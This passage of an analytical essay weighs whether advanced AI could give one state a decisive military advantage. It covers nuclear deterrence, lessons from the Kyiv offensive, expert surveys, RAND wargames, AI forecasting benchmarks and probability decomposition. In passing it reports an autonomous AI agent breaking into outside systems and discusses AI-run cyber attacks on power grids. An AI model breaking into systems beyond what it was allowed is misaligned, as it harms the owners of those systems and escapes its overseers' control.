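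But the formula assumes that the targets fail independently, and a single cyber attack on the systems that pass on launch orders might disable all the targets at once. An attacker would probably have a better chance with this than with hunting submarines one by one. Fearon replies that countries can disconnect these systems from outside networks much more thoroughly and use codes on paper. He also expects the damage to be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons before the other side repaired its communications.

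Missile defence would have to be almost perfect. Aschenbrenner cites an Iranian attack on Israel to show how good it can be; the defenders reportedly stopped 99% of about 300 weapons. At that rate, about three weapons would get through a nuclear attack of the same size. Even against a perfect shield, a country could smuggle nuclear bombs across the border or hide them near ports. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that missile defences can't stop.

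AI may also help forces hide as much as it helps their enemies find them. Burdette's report recommends that the US military use AI for deception, and Fearon presents decoys as one of the main ways to counter better sensors.

The best reply to Fearon is that these countermeasures take time, and the defender has to know that it needs them. In a thought experiment, Pruet and colleagues suppose that by 2030 AI makes progress in underwater sensing ten times as fast. The field would then make a century's worth of progress in a decade, before the last of America's twelve planned Columbia-class submarines had first deployed. AI has shown promise in the search for superconductors that could make submarines easier to detect, but as of February 2026 it had not produced a confirmed breakthrough.

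Fearon also concedes that he has no answer to some imaginable abilities, such as an AI that could brainwash a country's leaders. He calls arguments in which AI can have any ability "AGI Calvinball", after a comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go. The complaint is fair, but surprises remain possible. His strongest point is that nobody could test a disarming strike, so a careful leader could not be confident of success. A reckless leader might still try one, and it might work.

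Even if no state is close to a decisive strategic advantage, a mistaken belief that a rival is could also be dangerous. Miles Brundage, another contributor to the RAND collection, warns that a state might strike first if it thought a rival was about to neutralise its nuclear weapons.

### Would the other side yield?

Russia's planners and many people in Washington expected the Ukrainian government to collapse or flee, and it did neither. Anyone who forecasts that a country will surrender to a state with superior AI is making a similar guess about how that country's leaders and people will behave, probably with even less evidence.

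Fearon compares conventional war to a wrestling match, where the stronger side can win even if it cares less about the outcome. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. A weaker country defending its existence may accept more risk than a stronger one that wants a concession. This helps explain why the United States has gained so little from North Korea.

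The leading state might also decline to use its advantage. Only the United States had nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and it did not attack the Soviet Union, although Hendrycks and colleagues recall that Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive strikes. In the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme but again held back. These are only two decisions by one country, and a government that feared being overtaken or losing control of its own AI might decide differently.

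In the recent war with Iran, American military superiority didn't bring a clear victory. The United States struck more than 13,000 targets, according to Foreign Policy, but the title of a piece listed on the website of CNAS, a Washington think tank, calls the outcome a stalemate. This is weak evidence about superintelligence, since the American lead was far smaller than the one Aschenbrenner describes.

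Supporters of the argument can reply that a decisive strategic advantage doesn't depend on anyone's willingness to yield. If the leading state can disarm a country and then police it with machines, the population will lose even if it refuses to cooperate. Aschenbrenner also suggests that drones could threaten every opposing leader and official individually, which would put the people who decide whether to fight in danger from the start. Ukraine's leaders were in danger too, but Russia could not reach them.

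That reply works only if the leading state can disarm its rival. If some of the rival's nuclear weapons survive, officials who expect to die anyway have little reason not to use them.

### Is command beyond AI?

Some sceptics doubt that AI could run a war at all. Cameron Hunter and Bleddyn Bowen argued in *We'll Never Have a Model of an AI Major-General* (2023) that commanders have to find the best explanation for incomplete evidence in new situations. Machine learning generalises from past examples, they said, and more data or computing power will not make it capable of the reasoning commanders need.

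A strict version of this view is hard to reconcile with what models can do in late 2026. AI has solved famous open problems in mathematics, which takes more than repeating old examples, and it often finishes software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Pruet and colleagues report that AI can forecast world events about as accurately as experts. Forecasting from incomplete and conflicting reports is a large part of a commander's job.

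A weaker version of the view is more convincing. Pruet and colleagues note that AI has progressed faster on problems with clear right and wrong answers. A mathematician can check a proof, and Mythos raises few false alarms partly because it can test a suspected flaw by building an exploit. A commander has no such test for whether the enemy is about to collapse. Fearon thinks AI might improve military simulations, but he expects it to be very hard to tell whether their predictions are better or "highly misleading".

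But human commanders have the same problem, and in February 2022 many of them judged badly. An AI that makes mistakes could still give one side an advantage if the other side's generals make more.

AI could also help just by looking further ahead. Pruet and colleagues describe traps in which a move looks good for several steps but then turns out badly, so only a planner who thinks far enough ahead avoids it. The advance on Kyiv looked a bit like this, because driving quickly down the roads worked well until supplies ran short. Software used to test what would happen if the city held out for a week could have revealed the problem, though a good supply officer could have spotted it too.

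### How the Ukraine comparison could mislead

The most serious problem with the comparison is that an AI lead could be much larger than Russia's advantage over Ukraine. Russia and Ukraine fought with broadly similar weapons, many of them Soviet designs. By Lanchester's square law, and counting the Russian troops at the border, Ukraine needed soldiers only 1.36 times as effective as Russia's to fight to a draw. Forecasters could easily be wrong by that much. If AI made each attacker ten times as effective, the defenders would have to be 13.6 times as effective as the original attackers to fight to a draw. Even if forecasters underrated the defenders by a factor of five, the attackers would still win. The law is crude, but errors like those of 2022 matter most when the two sides are fairly closely matched. If the AI lead were very large, the Gulf War would be a better guide than Kyiv.

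AI might also fix many of the problems Russia had. A planning system could have detected the crowded roads, the old maps and the lack of a fallback, and checked whether strikes had worked.

But people caused many of the faults, including by keeping the plan secret and assuming that Ukrainians would hardly resist. A planning system given this assumption would have produced a better-organized version of the same plan. AI would have helped only if leaders had let planners use it to test such assumptions and had listened to the results. Some governments may find this easier than others, so the same AI could be much more useful to one than to another.

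Machines don't lose morale, either. Drones would have carried on where unprepared Russian soldiers faltered. A largely robotic army could take losses that no government would accept among its own people. It would still need fuel, spare parts and communications, and the people on the other side could still decide to resist. The war in Ukraine shows that huge numbers of drones can be lethal without bringing a quick victory, but both sides had them, so it doesn't show what would happen if only one did.

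Finally, AI has often improved faster than people predicted. Pruet and colleagues recall that AlphaGo reached superhuman play at Go in 2016, far earlier than many knowledgeable people thought possible. Mythos was ahead of a trend that was already rising quickly. People who dismiss claims about future AI as exaggerated because experts exaggerated Russia's strength may be correcting for overestimation when the likelier error is underestimation.

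Forecasters may be better, though, at predicting how fast AI will improve than at predicting what a government could do with it. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach reviewed the predictions in *Situational Awareness* and found them more convincing on computing and energy than on political coalitions.

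## Surveys, wargames and probability estimates of AI's military effect

People who argue about whether AI could give one state a decisive strategic advantage seldom say how likely they think it is. In their OpenAI paper, for example, Pruet and colleagues deliberately avoid predicting timelines or how capable AI will become. Most of the numbers published in 2025 and 2026 are for related questions, such as whether AI will make a clash between great powers more likely.

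### Expert surveys and crowd questions

In *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) surveyed American security practitioners for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. Brandt and Segal surveyed members of the Council on Foreign Relations and its partner institutes for *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives results from LEAP, a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public who regularly answer questions about AI's future. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* gives a crowd forecast on cyber attacks.

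| Who answered, and when | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 111 US practitioners, 30 April–15 July 2026 (Tkeshelashvili and colleagues) | How will AI reshape conflict? | 32% unsure, 23% new great-power conflict, 19% more regional conflicts, 15% no significant change |
| The same 111 | Will AI raise the risk of US–China escalation? | 54% raise, 7% reduce, 27% uncertain |
| 362 foreign policy experts, 30 April–16 June 2026 (Brandt and Segal) | Who will be able to build the most advanced AI in 2035? | 46% two or three actors, 54% dozens |
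| LEAP panel, 19 May–10 June 2026 (Forecasting Research Institute) | Will an AI-driven event kill 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050? | Median 62% for experts, 70% for superforecasters |
| Online crowd, early 2026 (RAND Forecasting Initiative) | Will a state's AI-enabled cyber attack seriously disrupt critical infrastructure in a G20 country before 1 July 2026? | 15% |

Only the last two rows contain probabilities. The other percentages are shares of people. For example, the 54% in the second row is the share of practitioners who expected risk to increase, and each of them might have expected only a tiny increase.

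Tkeshelashvili and colleagues' survey findings on conflict don't include a probability that AI brings one state a decisive strategic advantage. They invited 350 people, whom they found through professional networks, and warn that those who answered may care more about AI than their colleagues do. In *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026), Tkeshelashvili adds that the survey closed just before an autonomous AI agent broke into outside systems. Still, the most common answer about the future of conflict was "unsure", which compares well with how certain many experts sounded about Russia in 2022.

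Brandt and Segal's question bears on whether one state could get far ahead. Their respondents mostly chose one end of the scale or the other, and only 10% scored near the middle. By their figures, about 57% of respondents aged 35 to 64 expected a few actors to dominate, against 32% of those aged 65 or over, so the slight majority for "dozens" depends on how many older members happened to reply. The "two or three actors" could also be in rival countries, so choosing that answer is not the same as forecasting one state's lead.

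LEAP's forecasters ranked military systems below infrastructure errors and cyber attacks as a likely source of a major harm event. An autonomous weapon that killed 50 people by mistake would count as such an event, though it might not change the balance of power. LEAP has also run a survey wave on security and geopolitics, which is a better source of forecasts about military power. LEAP's median forecasts don't show how much the experts disagreed or how uncertain each one was. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that each of these accounted for about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts.

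The crowd question could not count a Russian attack on Ukraine's power grid, because Ukraine is not in the G20. Russia is a member, so a Ukrainian attack on its grid could have counted. In December 2025, forecasters on the same site put the chance of a Chinese attack on Taiwan within six months at 1%, according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative. That question doesn't mention AI. The estimate might change if AI changed the military balance, but it also changes for many other reasons.

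### What a wargame can show

RAND has held more games about advanced AI than it has published reports on them. Rich Girven of RAND counted 52 runs of nine scenarios over about a year, with more than 1,400 player hours. Each run lasted two hours, so runs averaged about 13 players. RAND now gives the total as "hundreds" on its *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* page.

In these "Day After AGI" exercises, players take the roles of senior US officials and face a crisis that is also a sign of where AI is heading. A player acting as the national security adviser leads the discussion (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025, *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*). The players work out what the crisis means and recommend a response. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of one such exercise.

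A game like this can bring out an option nobody had considered, or reveal that two officials understand the same warning differently. It can also show that a government lacks something it would need. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) lists capabilities the United States should build, including better monitoring of how dangerous technology spreads and more counterintelligence. These recommendations could be right even if the crisis in the game is very unlikely.

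The result of a wargame is not a probability. The designers decide that the crisis happens, so the game can't be used to estimate how often such a crisis would occur. Designers may not even pick the most likely crisis. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* describes five scenarios chosen "not only for plausibility" but also to provoke thought.

Repeating a wargame a few times helps less than one might expect. Suppose the players make the same choice in all four runs of a game. If they had only a 47% chance of making that choice in each run, they would still make it all four times in about 5% of such sets. Four matching results are therefore compatible with a choice that players would make only about half the time. Many more runs would fix this, and language models could play them for little money, but the results would show what those models do under those instructions, and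 a president might act differently.

Games about AI rely on inputs that are even less reliable than the scores for tanks and training in the Baltic wargames. Kuntz (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence And War*, found no sign that the Pentagon had department-wide measures of military AI's accuracy, whether for use in the field, in command centres or in wargames. A designer who gives one side a network that finds and hits targets across a whole theatre has to guess its error rate. According to Kuntz, no network close to that size is publicly known to exist. If the guess is wrong, the game's results may mostly reflect that error.

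### AI systems as forecasters

AI itself might supply better probabilities. The main test is ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs. It scores AI systems on questions about events that haven't happened yet, so they can't have read the answers, and compares their scores with those of superforecasters from an earlier round.

In October 2025 the best model in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* had a Brier score of 0.101, against 0.081 for the superforecasters (lower scores are better). The institute expected the models to catch up in late 2026, but according to its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, they did so by July. Systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters overall. Cassi's was also the first AI system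 to rank above them on questions taken from forecasting sites and prediction markets.

*What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*, written in spring 2026 by Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' work, had stressed the superforecasters' large lead on those questions. The lead was gone within months, but some of Good Judgment's other objections still hold. The superforecasters answered in a hurry and without working in teams. They also answered in 2024, so ForecastBench has to adjust for the difficulty of different questions to compare them with today's systems.

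Good Judgment also noted that some models copy the market price when they have it. GPT-4.5 gave exactly the market's number on 26 of 122 questions. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, looked at all 527 forecasters tested by ForecastBench by August. Of those with enough finished market questions, 442 did worse than the price supplied to them, and none, including the superforecasters, clearly beat it. This matters for military AI because most questions about it have no market price to copy.

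ForecastBench's coverage of war is limited. It generates some questions from ACLED, a database of violent events, as Epoch AI notes, and some of its market questions are about casualties. Its main scores don't separate questions about war from the rest, let alone questions about who wins. VIEWS, a model run by peace researchers in Oslo and Uppsala, projected 28,300 battle deaths in Ukraine for 2026, according to AllMind AI's *AI model warns of deadliest conflict zones in 2026*. Even an accurate forecast of deaths wouldn't show which side was winning.

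A forecasting test for AI models would be hard to build from war outcomes. Nobody can use the battle for Kyiv, because its outcome is in every current model's training data, and few large wars start in any year. Testers could instead ask models whether particular towns will change hands by particular dates. The war in Ukraine alone would provide many such questions, though a model that answered them well might still forecast the first week of a new war badly.

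There is less evidence on unusual, long-range questions. In July 2026 Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* asked two AI systems for the probability of a US–China treaty to slow AI down, with cryptographic checks on data centres. Their estimates were 1% and 2.2%. The blog's author, Scott Alexander, didn't accept these estimates because nobody had shown that the systems were good at such questions. This is a fair reason for doubt, but Alexander also admitted to having a stake in the treaty. The agreement between the two systems adds little if they rely on similar models, because they could share an error, as hundreds of forecasters could about Kyiv.

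Even superforecasters might underestimate AI progress. Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute (FRI)* reports that in an earlier tournament, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to AI advances that then happened, while experts on the subject gave 24.6%. But a fair comparison would also include the advances that didn't happen, because counting only those that did favours whoever gave higher probabilities.

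### Building an estimate from steps

When Astral Codex Ten asked one of these systems whether Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040, it listed several things that all had to go right and answered 7%. An analyst can treat a military forecast in the same way. Suppose that on 23 February 2022 someone wanted the probability that Russia would invade and Kyiv would fall within a week. One possible list of steps is:

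1. Russia sends a large force toward Kyiv.
2. The force reaches the city within days.
3. It arrives with enough supplies and working units to attack.
4. It breaks through the defenders.
5. Resistance in the city ends before the week is over.

As with the steps of the airport plan, each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened, and the forecast is their product. All the inputs here are illustrations:

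$$0.9^5 = 0.59, \qquad 0.8^5 = 0.33, \qquad 0.6^5 = 0.08$$

An analyst who calls each step "likely" could mean any of these probabilities, and the resulting estimates differ by a factor of more than seven. It is more useful to work backwards from the forecast. Anyone who gave Kyiv a 90% chance of falling by this route needed an average probability of about 98% for each step. The first two steps happened, but the third mostly did not.

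The method can also mislead in the other direction. Ten steps at 0.8 each multiply to only 0.11, so an analyst can make almost anything look unlikely by splitting it into more steps without raising the probability of each. An analyst who splits one step at 0.8 into two equally likely steps should give each about 0.89.

Shared causes matter even more. Suppose there is an even chance that the Ukrainian defence is brittle, which makes every step 0.95 likely, or solid, which makes every step 0.65 likely. Each step taken alone still averages 0.8, but the forecast is

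$$\frac{0.95^5 + 0.65^5}{2} = 0.44$$

instead of 0.33. The reason is that each success is evidence of a brittle defence. After the first step succeeds, the second is 0.83 likely, and by the fifth the figure is 0.90. An analyst who leaves every step at 0.8 has forgotten to learn from the earlier ones.

The speed of AI progress is the shared cause behind the five premises for a decisive strategic advantage in AI. LEAP's experts also treat it as a cause of AI-related catastrophe. Their median probability of such a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2050 was 1% if progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid.

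But the premises are unlikely to be equally strong. If four of them each have a probability of 0.8 and defeating nuclear deterrence has a probability of 0.1, the product is about 0.04. Because the product can never exceed its smallest factor, studying the weakest premise improves the estimate most, while evidence about chips or test scores may hardly change the estimate.

A state might also have more than one route to the same advantage. It might disable a rival's launch orders by hacking, find and destroy the weapons themselves, or build a defence that stops them. If each route has a 0.1 chance and they are independent, the chance that at least one works is

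$$1-(1-0.1)^3 = 0.27$$

If all three routes depended on the same breakthrough and would succeed or fail together, the total probability would stay at 0.1. Shared causes lower the probability when any one route is enough, but raise it when every step must succeed. A forecaster will underrate the risk by considering only one route, and may overrate it by adding routes as if they were independent.

### Two sample questions

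Writing a forecasting question that can be scored is harder than it looks. In June 2026, LEAP's median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models. The suspension didn't count because Anthropic had already released both models.

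The first sample question asks about an intermediate sign:

> Between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2028, will one state's AI-run cyber attack cut off electricity to at least one million people in another state for 24 hours or more? The question resolves yes if, by 30 June 2029, the government of the affected country publishes a report that blames another state, gives the size and length of the power cut, and finds that an AI system carried out the break-in without step-by-step human direction. Otherwise it resolves no.

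A yes would require an attack well beyond the six-hour power cut that Russian hackers caused in Ukraine in 2015. But the question could wrongly resolve no if the affected government hid the damage or took too long to investigate. A state might also be able to carry out such an attack but save it for a war. Even a yes might show little about who is ahead, because nearly all hackers may use AI in this way by 2028. Asking a second question without the AI condition would help to separate more frequent attacks from a change in how hackers carry them out.

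The second asks about an outcome:

> Between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2035, will a nuclear-armed state lose all its usable nuclear weapons because of another state's attack or threat? The question covers every state that had nuclear weapons on 1 January 2027. It resolves yes if at least two of Reuters, the Associated Press and Agence France-Presse report as fact, by 31 March 2036, that this has happened. Otherwise it resolves no.

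This question comes closer to a decisive strategic advantage, but it could resolve yes without AI if, for example, a large power destroyed a small arsenal with ordinary bombs. It could also resolve no even if one state had the advantage but chose not to use it, as the United States held back from 1945 to 1949. If one state did come to dominate the rest, it might control what the news agencies report. Forecasters would also have little reason to care about their scores in such a world, so they have little to gain by taking that possibility seriously now.

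We would also learn little from the scores. If the event doesn't happen, a forecaster who said 1% gets a Brier score of 0.0001 and one who said 10% gets 0.01. Both scores look excellent, although the second forecaster thought the event ten times as likely as the first did.

A panel could decide in 2036 whether AI was responsible, but forecasters would then be predicting the panel's opinion rather than AI's actual role. The two are easy to confuse, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* needed a correction because it had misframed a question of this kind.

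### The costs of being wrong

A government that overrates a rival's AI may rush its own systems into service before testing them, start a war by sabotaging the rival's data centres, or abandon an ally it wrongly thinks is doomed. If it underrates the rival's AI, it may leave its nuclear forces exposed or its power grid undefended until it is too late to fix either. A government can also make both mistakes at once. One respondent in the study by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues thought that leaders overestimate what AI can do now and in the near future, but underestimate how hard it is to build into military equipment.

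The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026, which Tkeshelashvili and colleagues quote, states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". This is mainly a judgement about how bad each outcome would be, so we can't infer from someone's agreement or disagreement with it how likely they think a rival's breakthrough is.

To see how costs should enter, suppose a precaution costs *C* and would prevent a loss *L* if the rival really has the capability. Ignoring everything else, it is worth taking when the probability *p* of that capability satisfies

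$$p > \frac{C}{L}$$

In an invented example, a government faces a possible loss of 100, which either of two measures would prevent. Protecting the systems that pass on launch orders has a downside of 1, so it is worth doing if the probability of the loss is above 1%. Sabotaging a rival's AI project has a downside of 40, mostly because it might start a war, so it is worth doing only if the probability is above 40%. At 5%, the government should protect its systems but not sabotage the rival's project.

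An analyst who believes the 5% can argue for protection just as well by reporting 5% as by reporting 50%, because protection costs so little. The analyst may still be tempted to report 50%, because underrating the danger seems the worse mistake. That would probably get the protection built, but it would also justify the sabotage. Officials would have no way of knowing that the number already included a safety margin, and they might add another.
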